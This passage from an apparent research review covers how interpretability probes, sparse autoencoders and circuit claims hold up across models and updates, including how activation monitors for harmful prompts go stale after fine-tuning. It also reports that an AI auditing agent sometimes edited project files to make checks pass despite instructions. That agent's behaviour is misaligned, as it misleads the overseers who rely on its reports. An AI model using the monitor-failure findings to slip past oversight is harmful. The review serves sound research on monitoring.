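The developmental result is weaker than it looks. The curves correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same model size and 0.95 between sizes, but any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, so the experiment does not show that they do the same job in each model. The experiment was meant to be an easy case, with a simple and useful behaviour in models that share an architecture and training data. If position varies even here, a claim about a particular layer is unlikely to hold for unrelated models.

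### Weak and strong universality

Universality is the idea that separately trained models arrive at similar solutions. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which models converge on similar algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, in which their internal representations also converge.

Weak universality has more support, because similar attention patterns, features and circuits recur across models, tasks and scales. But how similar they appear depends on how detailed the comparison is. For example, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M both solve the indirect object task, but in Franco and colleagues' experiment, the two models' circuits varied with different aspects of the prompt, so a detailed account of one circuit would be misleading if applied to the other.

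Most evidence for strong universality comes from metrics that compare the representations of two models, but Barez and colleagues cite recent work that found those results fragile. Models can form different representations when their architecture, data or course of training differs.

If only the weak form holds, a complete account of one model may not carry over to the next. Trott quotes a 2020 essay in which Olah and colleagues wrote that researchers would then have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Automated methods that analyse each new model from scratch would reduce this problem, but only if their results are reliable, and the experiments on circuit discovery give reasons to doubt that they are.

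### Moving a probe to a different model

Probes are a more practical way to test strong universality. If two models organise information in the same way, a probe trained on one should work on the other, though not directly. Their activation vectors may have different lengths, and even when the lengths match, numbers in the same position mean different things in each model.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid this problem by describing each input by its angles to a fixed set of reference examples, called anchors. If g(x) is the model's activation on input x, and a₁ to aₖ are the anchors, then the relative representation is

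R(x) = [angle(g(x), g(a₁)), …, angle(g(x), g(aₖ))]

where angle(u, v) = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)). Suppose an input lies 20 degrees from one anchor and 70 degrees from another. Rotating the whole activation space changes every coordinate but leaves both angles the same. The list also has one entry per anchor whatever the size of the model, so the same probe can read it from any model. In the main version, g(x) joins the activations from all layers into one long vector, which means nobody has to decide which layers correspond.

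The researchers trained a probe on one model and applied it to a second model without using any labels from the second. When they had several source models, they picked the one whose probe worked best on the other labelled models. The table gives average AUCs.

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
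| Right answer, MMLU (two choices) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Right answer, TruthfulQA (two choices) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails prompts | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

Chance is 0.5, so the maths probe kept (0.780 − 0.5)/(0.818 − 0.5), or 88%, of its advantage over guessing. By contrast, ordinary trivia probes performed at chance when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activations have the same length.

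This is decent evidence that the models arrange examples in similar ways. In another test, Bakker and Louizos hid which anchor was which and tried to match the anchors of two models using only the distances between them. They matched 20.7% correctly, against 0.16% by chance. But a shared arrangement of examples is a much looser similarity than shared features or circuits.

Transfer can also fail completely. On TruthfulQA, every probe from another model was near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, the least accurate model on that dataset, although a probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself worked well. One possible reason is that accurate models usually give the right answer, so probes trained on them may have learned to detect the answer the model is about to give rather than the correct one. The maths probe had an AUC of 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.787. Without labels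 for the new model, no one could tell these failures from the successes, so a transferred probe still needs a labelled test before anyone relies on it.

### Frozen probes after an update

Updates to a single model are more frequent than replacements, and many of them look harmless. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested whether probes trained on the original model still work after three common kinds of update:

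- Quantization stores the model's numbers with fewer bits, to save memory and computation.
- LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model by training small additional matrices while the original weights stay fixed.
- QLoRA does the same on top of a quantized model.

The probes were logistic regressions that read the activation at the last token of a prompt in Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They detected four properties: whether the prompt was harmful, whether it contained personal information, whether the stakes were high, and whether it was truly unsafe or only looked unsafe, which Duan calls refusal-compliance.

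Duan combined two models, four properties, twelve updates, six layers and five probes, each trained on a different sample of the data. This would give 2,880 combinations, or cells, but three of the updates were kinds of quantization available only for Qwen, which left 2,520. In each cell, Duan measured the frozen probe's AUC before and after the update and counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a large drop.

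| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | AUC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, five kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The large gap between quantization and fine-tuning appears in both models and remains when the cutoff for a large drop is set anywhere from 0.03 to 0.07. One likely reason is that developers design quantization to keep the model's outputs the same and use fine-tuning to change them.

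The exact percentages are much less certain than they would be if the 2,520 cells were independent. Merging adds the LoRA matrices to the original weights, which leaves the computation essentially unchanged, so the second and third rows of the table count the same fine-tuning twice. The 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from just eight fine-tuning runs, four for each model, because each run is counted across many layers and training samples. When Duan repeated the safety fine-tuning with three seeds, the median change in AUC varied by up to 0.024, which is not small compared with the medians in the table.

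### Which probes went stale

The results also varied greatly by property.

| Property | AUC before update | Median change in AUC | Median change in share caught at 1% false alarms | Large drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% |

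These rates average over all updates, and a third of the cells for each property involve quantization, which rarely caused a large drop. For personal information, the counts imply that at least 82% of the fine-tuned cells had a large drop. That figure is more relevant than the overall 57% for anyone who plans to fine-tune a model.

A small change in AUC can also hide a larger practical loss. The median AUC for high stakes fell by only 0.014, but at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary prompts, the share of real cases the probe caught fell by 11.7 percentage points. A monitor needs a similarly strict threshold to keep false alarms rare. However, the high-stakes data came from artificial templates, so the 11.7-point drop may not apply to real conversations.

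Duan suggests that personal information is fragile because it depends on fine details of the text, and because some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove it. The second reason cannot fully explain the result, since the probes for personal information lost about as much after other kinds of fine-tuning. These probes also started with the lowest AUC, so a smaller drop takes them below 0.70.

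### Whether the signal moved or disappeared

If a probe trained on the original model fails on an updated one, the updated model may no longer represent the property, or it may represent the property in a different direction. Suppose the first coordinate of the model's activations is +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, and the probe reads that coordinate. If fine-tuning moves this difference to the second coordinate, the old probe will fail, but a new probe trained on the updated model will work as well as the old one did on the original.

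Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells to test whether the information had disappeared or moved. In the median cell, the new probe recovered 98.1% of the lost performance, so the information had mostly moved.

This result was likely for these properties because all four labels describe the prompt, and an updated model still has to process the prompt's words. The dead salmon paper showed that even a network with random weights passes on enough information about its input for a probe to beat chance. A probe for the model's own behavior, such as whether it will deceive a user, could lose its signal without these tests revealing it.

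The results are less reassuring for training on code. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models a list of pairs such as "lock: balance", followed by distracting text, and asked for the word paired with one of the entries. They used a probe to predict the correct word from the activations. During Olmo-3-7B's reinforcement learning on coding problems, the accuracy of a frozen probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitting the probe at each checkpoint recovered about half of that loss, with accuracy falling only to 0.792.

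With ten pairs in the list, the model's accuracy on the task also fell from 59% to 51%, so some of the information may have become harder to find. But refitted probes showed no clear trend in another test in the same paper. Ravulapalli and Chadha do not claim to have determined whether the information moved or was lost. They also list several missing scripts and data files, including the raw data for these comparisons, so other researchers cannot yet fully reproduce the results.

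### Repairing a probe without labels

If the signal has only moved, it may be possible to move it back. Duan did this without labels for the property:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the original model and the updated one.
2. Fit a map A that turns each updated activation into something close to the original activation for the same prompt.
3. For each new prompt, apply A to the updated model's activation and give the result to the old probe.

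In the two-coordinate example, the fitted map would match the updated model's second coordinate to the original's first. Researchers can fit the map on any varied set of prompts, without labeling which ones are harmful.

Of the 216 cells tested, 111 needed repair, and Duan counted all 111 as repaired. Pairing the prompts at random or using a random rotation made the probes worse, so the maps had captured a real correspondence.

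A cell counted as repaired if it regained at least half of the lost AUC or if its AUC was above 0.70. This rule was generous, since as written, a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.80 could pass without improving. The average AUCs are better evidence. Realigned probes for personal information reached 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and those for harmfulness reached 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. These are the best results among the label-free methods, so a user who must choose a method in advance may do slightly worse.

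Realignment is also less necessary when the labels describe prompts. A prompt that was harmful before the update is still harmful afterwards, so the developer can run the old training set through the new model and fit a new probe with the old labels. Realignment is useful when the training data are no longer available, or when the labels depend on what the model does and someone would have to collect them again. It requires access to the original model's activations.

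### Anchored probes after an update

Relative representations might avoid the problem altogether if fine-tuning changes an activation's coordinates more than its angles to the anchors. Bakker and Louizos tested this on two Qwen2.5 models, using the dataset Duan used for refusal-compliance. They fine-tuned the models to refuse harmful requests and compared three kinds of frozen probe. The table shows the average change in AUC after fine-tuning on 256 examples.

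| Model and update | Ordinary probe, one layer | Anchored probe, six layers combined | Anchored probe, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, QLoRA | −0.093 | −0.042 | −0.074 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, LoRA | −0.097 | −0.033 | −0.068 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QLoRA | −0.048 | −0.001 | −0.067 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | −0.081 | −0.003 | −0.130 |

Anchored probes that combined six layers held up best in every case. But on the larger model, anchored probes that read one layer lost 0.130 after LoRA, while ordinary probes lost 0.081, so anchoring alone is not enough. Much of the benefit may come from combining layers, and an ordinary probe that read all six would be a fairer comparison.

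The anchors in these tests kept their activations from the original model, so the probe was comparing new activations with old ones. Running the anchors through the updated model might make them shift together with the test prompts. This roughly halved the single-layer loss on the larger model after LoRA, from 0.130 to 0.067. With 512 fine-tuning examples, however, it increased the six-layer probe's loss on the smaller model from 0.036 to 0.065. Bakker and Louizos conclude that rerunning the anchors is not a reliable replacement.

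These results also cast doubt on two of Duan's more specific findings. QLoRA looked more damaging than LoRA in the 2,520 cells, but the QLoRA models were trained only on safety data, while the LoRA average also included two other kinds of training. When Bakker and Louizos used the same data for both methods, QLoRA did more damage in two of four comparisons and less in the other two. Refusal-compliance, the most stable property in Duan's results, lost 0.05 to 0.10 on average in Bakker and Louizos's experiments. The ranking of properties may therefore depend on the fine-tuning data, so a developer should not skip a test because a similar probe survived someone else's update.

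### Steering at different stages of training

Steering results can depend on the checkpoint too. When Pythia-1.4B's answer differed from the one their probe had read, Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed the model's activations towards the probe's answer. This slightly lowered accuracy at the 8,000-step checkpoint, from 25.5% to 23.8%, but raised it from 32.3% to 75.3% at the end of training.

At the earlier checkpoint, pushing towards the true answer already corrected 239 of 298 mistakes, while pushing towards the probe's answer corrected only 56. The activations could therefore already influence the output, and the probe's frequent wrong choices were probably at least part of the problem. Someone who tested only this checkpoint might miss this and conclude that the model does not respond to such interventions. The layer also differed between checkpoints, so the totals do not show how much of the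 later improvement came from better probes.

### Measuring drift without a probe

Testing every probe after every update takes work, and some developers may want a general warning that the model's representations have changed. Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, compared three measures that need no labels. Each uses the activations of two model versions on the same inputs:

- Shesha calculates the distance between every pair of inputs in each version, then checks whether the two versions rank the pairs in the same order. Drift is 1 minus the rank correlation.
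- Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also compares how the inputs relate to each other, but gives most weight to the directions in which the activations vary most.
- Procrustes distance rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining difference.

Across 23 pairs of base models and their instruction-tuned versions, average drift was 25.1% when measured with Shesha and 12.9% with CKA. The two percentages are on different scales, so the larger one does not show that Shesha is more sensitive, although Raju, who developed Shesha, takes the difference to mean that it detects nearly twice as much change.

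A better comparison is how well each measure tracks a loss of performance. When Raju added increasing noise to the activations of 26 text-embedding models, all three measures predicted the fall in accuracy about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.927 for Shesha, 0.937 for CKA and 0.935 for Procrustes.

With a fixed alarm threshold of 5%, Shesha warned earlier than CKA in 19 of the 26 models. Procrustes warned earliest but also raised many false alarms. When accuracy had barely changed, it raised an alarm 44% of the time according to the text, or 38.7% according to a figure, compared with about 7% for Shesha. Most of these differences may come from using the same threshold for measures with different scales. An analysis that did not depend on the threshold gave nearly identical AUCs of 0.990 for Shesha, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA.

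A more serious weakness of all three measures is that they can miss a change that makes a probe stale. Suppose an update swaps the first two coordinates of every activation. A probe that reads the first coordinate would now read the wrong one, and its accuracy could drop to chance. But the swap doesn't change the distances between activations, so Shesha and CKA would show no drift, and Procrustes would undo the swap before measuring drift. Raju describes Shesha as sensitive to rotation. That is true of a version that splits the coordinates into two halves, but the formula for comparing model versions uses distances between whole activations, which rotation doesn't change.

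A frozen probe can fail even when the information is still easy to read. The noise experiment doesn't test for this, because it measured accuracy with classifiers trained on the noisy activations. It shows that drift can predict when information has become harder to read.

Duan tried to predict which probes would go stale from facts known before the update, such as the type of update, the layer and the probe's original accuracy. For an unseen type of update, the predicted ranking of drops in probe performance correlated at 0.72 with the real ranking, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average of past results. For an unseen model, the gain was much smaller (0.67 compared with 0.64), though the predictor had only one other model to learn from. The ranking could help a developer with hundreds of probes decide which to check first. However, a developer who already has a labelled set of prompts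 can measure the drops directly by rerunning it on the updated model.

### Reusing sparse autoencoders

SAEs take far more computation to train than probes, so there is more to gain from reusing them. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, tested this on GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B after removing half of the weights in their attention and MLP layers. The pruning method removes the weights with the lowest importance:

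importance of a weight = |weight| × size of the activations it multiplies

A large weight may therefore go if its input is usually close to zero.

The researchers then compared the original SAE with one trained on the pruned model. In the layer 12 residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance in the pruned model's activations, and the new one explained 88.3%. On RAVEL, the original scored lower than the new SAE for a city's country (0.58 compared with 0.64) but higher for a Nobel laureate's country of birth (0.79 compared with 0.63).

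The comparison for the MLP layer is harder to trust. Before any SAE is inserted, the pruned model's prediction loss should be the same in every test, but it is 5.06 in the test of the original SAE and about 3.13 in the others, so the settings must have differed.

Gupte and colleagues also pruned a quarter of the SAE's own weights and found it still worked about as well as a newly trained one. They present pruning as an alternative to retraining that takes little compute, but the unpruned SAE usually did as well or better, so pruning mainly saves space. Part of their evidence comes from SCR and TPP, the two metrics Chanin later recommended dropping.

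These tests show that an old dictionary can still describe a pruned model's activations fairly well. They don't check whether each feature still responds to the concept in its label, which matters more to someone who uses a single feature as a monitor. The results also don't extend to quantization or fine-tuning. Duan cites separate work in which quantization damaged SAE features even though the model predicted text as well as before, so SAE features may be more sensitive to quantization than probes are.

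If researchers train a new SAE for each version, a feature missing from the new dictionary may still be in the new model, because even two SAEs trained on the same model differ. They therefore need a second SAE for the old model as a baseline. Another option is a crosscoder, a related tool that can learn one dictionary from both versions at once. Barez and colleagues describe it as the usual approach for comparing two models, though it takes much more computation than an ordinary SAE.

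## Sets of metrics proposed for routine use

Several groups have proposed metric stacks, which are sets of tests that researchers would report together, because a finding can pass one test and fail another. For example, a probe can survive a model update but still depend on the wording of its test prompts, and a circuit can pass an intervention test but change when someone resamples the data. None of these stacks has become standard. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of that field, notes that researchers have no agreed way to assess whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable.

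### Scoring an artifact

Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions, each with example formulas:

- Attribution faithfulness is how well a method's importance scores match the effects of real interventions. The main metric is the correlation between the two across inputs.
- Completeness is how much of the behaviour the artifact accounts for. Besides loss recovered and unexplained variance, it includes the share of prompts on which intervening has at least some minimum effect.
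- Stability covers changes of seed, analysis settings and wording.
- Causal validity combines necessity, sufficiency and specificity.
- Human interpretability is whether an explanation helps people. If people predict a model's answers correctly 60% of the time without an explanation and 72% with it, its utility is 12 percentage points.

Some of the formulas can mislead. Specificity is the size of an intervention's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on the target and all the control behaviours. If removing a component damages all these behaviours equally, its specificity is 0.5 with one control behaviour and 0.1 with nine, so a specificity score means little without the number of controls.

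The share of prompts affected can also overstate completeness. If a task needs two attention heads and the analyst finds only one, removing that head affects every prompt. Coverage is then 100%, although the analyst has missed half the mechanism.

Sensitivity to settings is the highest result minus the lowest, divided by the average, so it depends on how many settings are tried. If two settings give 0.8 and 0.9, the sensitivity is 0.1/0.85, or 0.12. Adding a third setting that gives 0.5 raises it to 0.55. Trying more settings can widen the range but never narrow it, so an analyst who tests more thoroughly may report a worse figure.

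Many more metrics exist for explanations of individual predictions, such as saliency maps. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) sorted the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups. Eighteen of the groups directly measure fidelity, meaning whether an explanation reflects the model's real reasoning, and only two measure whether repeated runs give the same explanation. The researchers also found that few metrics have a clear threshold for a good explanation.

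Dembinsky and colleagues sort the metrics in their catalogue by how much they interfere with the model. Some need only the explanation, the model's outputs or slightly altered inputs, so an analyst can apply them to the explanation that a user will see. Others require randomising or retraining the model, or building a dataset with known answers. These test the explanation method, and Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a good result does not show that a particular explanation in use is good.

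### Grading a claim

Mechanistic Validity, a website whose taxonomy dates from May 2026, instead grades claims that a certain circuit carries out a certain computation. It has 27 criteria, grouped into five types of validity:

- Construct validity: is the proposed circuit a coherent, clearly defined thing?
- Internal validity: did the intervention on the circuit cause the effect?
- External validity: does the claim hold in other conditions?
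- Measurement validity: are the scores trustworthy?
- Interpretive validity: does the conclusion match the evidence?

The external criteria are based on ideas from pharmacology. For example, the effect should grow with the strength of the intervention, as a drug's effect grows with its dose. Mechanistic Validity's *Criteria* page requires researchers to report which instrument they used and the value they obtained for every criterion a claim meets.

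The most specific thresholds concern reliability. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion M1* page recommends scoring at least 100 random subsamples, each with 80% of the prompts. It also recommends a 95% interval no wider than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a standard deviation of no more than 0.02 across at least three seeds.

The subsampling rule probably understates the uncertainty. If the analyst draws each subsample without replacement, the subsamples overlap heavily and their scores vary too little. For an average over prompts, the standard deviation of those scores is √(0.2/0.8), or half, of the true standard error. An interval that just meets the limit of 0.05 should therefore be about 0.10 wide. Drawing full-sized samples with replacement avoids this problem.

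Mechanistic Validity uses the evidence for each claim to place it in one of five tiers: proposed, causally suggestive, mechanistically supported, triangulated or validated. Its pages are not yet consistent about these tiers. *Verdict Anatomy* lets a claim reach the third tier with specificity only partly addressed, while the page for that tier requires specificity in full. *The Five Validity Types* swaps the third and fourth tiers and states that no published paper has reached the top tier, but *Case Studies* places an account of modular addition in a toy transformer there. Two analysts could therefore give the same evidence different grades.

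Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, set three broader standards. An interpretation should be falsifiable, meaning some test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, which for them includes holding on inputs unlike those the researcher started with. It should also predict failures that nobody has yet observed.

In their example, a model translates "the doctor" into Spanish with a masculine article, and a neuron is active whenever it does. If every doctor in the data is male, the neuron could represent either doctors or men, and only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Sentences about male nurses or female doctors would distinguish between these two possibilities.

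Lee and colleagues rate SAEs, probes, attention maps and concept bottleneck models (which make predictions through expert-labelled concepts), and find that none meets all three standards. However, they give no scoring rule. They also give probes full marks for reproducibility, which is hard to reconcile with the honesty probe whose AUC fell almost to chance on paraphrased questions.

### Committing to a prediction in advance

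An analyst who looks at the results first can nearly always find an interpretation that fits them. *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, ICML 2026) presents the Predict-Intervene-Validate pipeline, which is meant to prevent this.

1. Predict: derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register it before generating the test data, and test it blind on new models.
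2. Intervene: change the mechanism at several strengths, with controls, and report the size of the effects.
3. Validate: check whether the claim holds under new conditions without adjusting any settings.

Bugaud applied the pipeline to a mechanism in Elman networks, a simple, early kind of recurrent network. On 300 new networks, the blind predictions had an AUC of 0.97. At the threshold chosen in advance, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and they identified 92.0% of the positive cases. Interventions broke the mechanism in all 393 trials, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. The procedure rejected 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses because they failed their registered thresholds.

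This design suits claims about a whole population of models. Training 300 new versions of a large language model to test one circuit is impractical. An analyst with a single model can still register predictions about new prompts, but successful predictions would support a claim about that model only.

### Rerunning the code

All of these proposals assume that the reported numbers are correct. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent called MechEvalAgent that reads an interpretability project's report, reruns its code and tests its findings on new models or data.

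The evaluation covered 30 projects. Ten were human-written code repositories that accompanied papers. AI agents produced the other 20, half by replicating known results and half by exploring open questions. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had a coherence failure, such as a conclusion that the evidence did not support.

A project counted as failing if it failed any single reproducibility check, including one for needlessly repetitive code, so the 90% figure does not mean that 90% of the findings were false. Bai and colleagues also ran the agent three times and recorded a failure if any run found one. If each run independently has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a sound item, the chance that at least one of the three does so is 14%.

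Some of the problems were serious. One AI-written report said its results strongly supported a circuit for indirect object identification, although the circuit's score was −4.2% of the model's. Another gave a correlation of 0.66 that became 0.72 on rerunning, because the original code had used only the first 20 examples, which was not disclosed. Among the human-written repositories, one lacked the code for two reported experiments and another contained a notebook that would not open.

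Human reviewers found 87 failures using the same checklist, and the agent caught 67 of them. It also reported 51 that the humans had not. If all 51 were genuine, the agent found 118 of 138 known failures, or 86%, and the humans found 63%. But some of the extra failures reflect different readings of the checklist. Only one person, an author of the paper, reviewed each project.

The agent usually took under half an hour for AI-generated projects and about an hour for human-written ones, while human reviewers averaged 2.2 hours. The full version agreed with the human reviewers on over 80% of items, but without permission to run code, the agent agreed on only about 45%. The agent also needed supervision because in early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to make a check pass, despite instructions not to.

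### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it tests | What researchers report | Threshold | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barez and colleagues | Five dimensions of an artifact | All five, with baselines and failure cases | None fixed | A rule for conflicting results |
| Mechanistic Validity | 27 criteria for a circuit claim | Instrument and value for each criterion met | Interval at most 0.05 wide; standard deviation at most 0.02 across seeds | Whether people can use the explanation |
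| Lee and colleagues | Falsifiability, reproducibility, predictive power | No fixed list | None | Formulas and procedures |
| Bugaud | Blind prediction, intervention, transfer | Registered prediction, effect sizes, confounds | Set in advance by the analyst | Mechanisms found in only one model |
| Dembinsky and colleagues | Seven properties of explanations | Depends on the metric chosen | Few metrics have one | Circuits and tests with people |
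| Bai and colleagues | Whether code runs, results recur and findings generalise | Plan, code, data, instructions and report | Pass or fail for each item | Whether another mechanism fits equally well |

The proposals largely complement each other. A project could pass every MechEvalAgent check and still describe the wrong mechanism, and strong causal evidence for a claim could come from code that nobody else can run.

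### The indirect object circuit under one framework

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* applies all 27 criteria to the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The table groups the resulting ratings.

| Type of validity | Met | Partly met or weak | Not tested or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Falsifiability; plausible structure | Minimality; agreement between methods | Specificity to the task |
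| Internal | Necessity; sufficiency | Consistency | Specificity of the damage; control of confounds |
| External | Size of effect | Graded response; robustness | Steering through the circuit; selectivity; other architectures |
| Measurement | Separation from random baselines | Invariance; breadth of the metric | Reliability; sensitivity; calibration |
| Interpretive | Stated level of explanation; matching evidence; coherent account | Exclusion of alternatives; scope | None |

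Each column contains nine criteria. The circuit fails none outright, but a claim satisfies a type of validity only if it meets all of that type's criteria, so the circuit satisfies none of the five types. The overall verdict is "causally suggestive", approaching "mechanistically supported".

The circuit meets the necessity and sufficiency criteria only conditionally, because its faithfulness drops from 87% to below 50% under other ablation methods. The case study concludes that the original choice of metric makes the circuit look better than it is. This conclusion is one-sided, since Miller and colleagues also found reasonable settings that put the score above 100%.

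The evidence for necessity has two further problems. The case study reports that removing the circuit lowers performance by 87%, but Wang and colleagues' 87% is the performance that remains when they remove everything else. It also reports that removing one name-mover head lowers the logit difference by about 1.2, roughly a third of its normal value, but Wang and colleagues found a drop of only 5% when they removed all the name movers together. An auditor would need to recheck these figures before accepting the pass.

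Other experiments address some of the gaps. Asiaee measured patching recovery for related circuits of 3 to 13 heads. After 2,000 tests, the intervals were only about 0.01 wide, so sampling error need not be an obstacle. Chen, Jin and colleagues found dissimilar but accurate circuits for this task, which supports the low rating for excluding alternatives.

Specificity is the most useful metric to add. The case study proposes removing the indirect object circuit and measuring performance on subject–verb agreement, then removing an agreement circuit and measuring performance on indirect object identification. If each removal damages only its own task, the circuits are at least partly separate. In GPT-2 small, this test requires little more than running the model on two sets of prompts.

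### An order of tests for a probe

No single proposal gives a complete order of tests from least to most resource-intensive. The two sequences below are a synthesis of the proposals and the experiments behind them, and nobody has evaluated either as a whole.

Suppose a developer trains a probe on an open 7-billion-parameter model to flag harmful requests. The probe's AUC is 0.95 on 200 harmful and 200 harmless test prompts.

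1. **Repeat the measurement.** Refit the probe on at least three resampled training sets and calculate an interval for the AUC. With 400 test prompts, the 95% interval is roughly 0.04 wide. This takes minutes once the developer has saved the activations. A steady result permits the claim that the probe separates prompts like these.
2. **Run controls.** Train the same kind of probe on randomly initialised copies of the model, and a simple classifier on word counts. If these reach 0.93, most of the original score reflects the wording of the prompts. If the original probe does clearly better, the developer can claim that it reads something the model learned. The copies need no training, so even 20 are affordable.
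3. **Change the inputs.** Fix the alarm threshold, then test reworded, translated and very long prompts. Report missed attacks and false alarms separately for each kind. The developer can then claim that the probe works as a monitor on the kinds of input that it passed.
4. **Intervene.** Push the model's activations along the probe's direction and check whether refusals change more than they do with random directions of equal length. Also check that unrelated answers stay the same. Success permits the claim that this direction affects refusal on the tested prompts.
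5. **Repeat the work on other models.** Only this supports a claim about models in general.

A developer who only wants a monitor can skip the fourth test, because a probe can give useful warnings even if the model never uses the information the probe reads. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the human visual system. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity in many parts of the system, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how people categorise the object.

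The developer should repeat the third test after any fine-tuning, since fine-tuning often makes frozen probes stale. After quantization or a change of input format, the developer should at least run a quick check on the labelled prompts. Lee and colleagues cite a refusal feature from chat-formatted text that did not generalise to ordinary web text. If the probe fails, the developer can refit it on the new model or inputs, but must then repeat the earlier tests.

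### An order of tests for a circuit

Suppose an analyst has found a circuit for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. Mechanistic Validity's *B — How to Write a Verdict Statement* includes a worked verdict for the same task and model, which starts with baselines and then tests necessity, sufficiency and specificity. This report puts sufficiency before necessity because many automatically discovered circuits cannot do their task at all, and there is little point in studying those further.

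| Test, from cheap to expensive | What a pass permits the analyst to claim |
|---|---|
| Fix the ablation method and metric, then rerun the code from a clean copy | The reported numbers follow from the code and data |
| Run the circuit alone and compare it with random circuits of the same size | This circuit can do the task on these prompts, under this ablation |
| Remove the circuit with two ablation methods, and compare with random removals | The model depends on something in this circuit |
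| Measure other tasks after removing it | The damage is mostly limited to this task |
| Look for removals that break the circuit but not the model | The circuit has no known important gap |
| Repeat the discovery with resampled prompts and other reasonable settings | These particular edges or layers recur |
| Repeat the work on other seeds, sizes and model families | The mechanism is general |

The second test needs a sample size. Asiaee gives a formula for an interval that reaches ε on either side of an average score between 0 and 1, when the analyst fixes the number of tests beforehand:

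n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.025, which gives an interval 0.05 wide, the maximum allowed, n is about 2,950. The betting method usually needs far fewer samples. To compare two circuits, the analyst should run both on the same prompts and interventions and calculate an interval for the difference between their scores, which often varies less than either score.

The verdict in the worked example treats 70% recovery as sufficient. The indirect object circuit would meet that threshold under one ablation and miss it under another, so the claim has to specify which ablation was used.

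A drop in performance after removal also needs careful interpretation. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region immediately stopped the birds from singing properly, but birds with permanent damage to the same region later recovered. The sudden intervention had disrupted downstream circuits. Ablating part of a neural network can likewise disturb components that play no special role in the task, so it is important to compare the result with random removals of the same size.

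If repeating circuit discovery gives different edges, the analyst should test each circuit on the prompts used to find the others before discarding the finding. Circuits that work equally well on all the prompts are evidence of what the model can do with these components, but not of where the computation must happen. Hu and colleagues recommend revising claims in this way. They treat the choice of unit, such as a head, a feature or a whole subspace, as a hypothesis that later tests can overturn, and warn against using their principles as a static checklist.

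The analyst should repeat the tests from the second one onwards after any change to the model's weights or the prompt template. If there is an equally good circuit in different layers, the analyst cannot claim that the behaviour depends on one location.

### Thresholds as conventions

No theory explains why an interval should be no wider than 0.05, or why the suggested cutoff for circuit overlap is a Jaccard index of 0.8. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds may lack a theoretical basis and will need calibration. A threshold can also be applied to the wrong quantity. For example, a circuit that recovers only 10% of a behaviour meets the reliability criterion if every measurement gives nearly 10%.

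An arbitrary threshold can still be useful if the analyst sets it beforehand, because this stops them from moving it to fit the result. Bugaud's 13 rejected hypotheses are an example. But registering a threshold in advance does not make its value sensible. Researchers could calibrate thresholds by comparing the scores of correct and deliberately wrong circuits in small transformers compiled from known programs.

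The intended use can also determine the threshold. A developer who screens a million ordinary prompts a day with a 1% false-alarm rate will get 10,000 false alarms. If reviewers can handle only 1,000, the rate can be at most 0.1%. When nobody uses a circuit to make decisions, there is no comparable constraint, so the thresholds for judging it will probably remain conventions for longer.

Lan and colleagues recommend that guidelines set only minimum requirements, and that nobody rely on an auditing system until researchers have tested and refined it in practice. Biologists similarly listed the minimum information that researchers must report about gene-activity experiments. Reporting this information makes results easier to check but doesn't show that they are correct.

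### Combined scores

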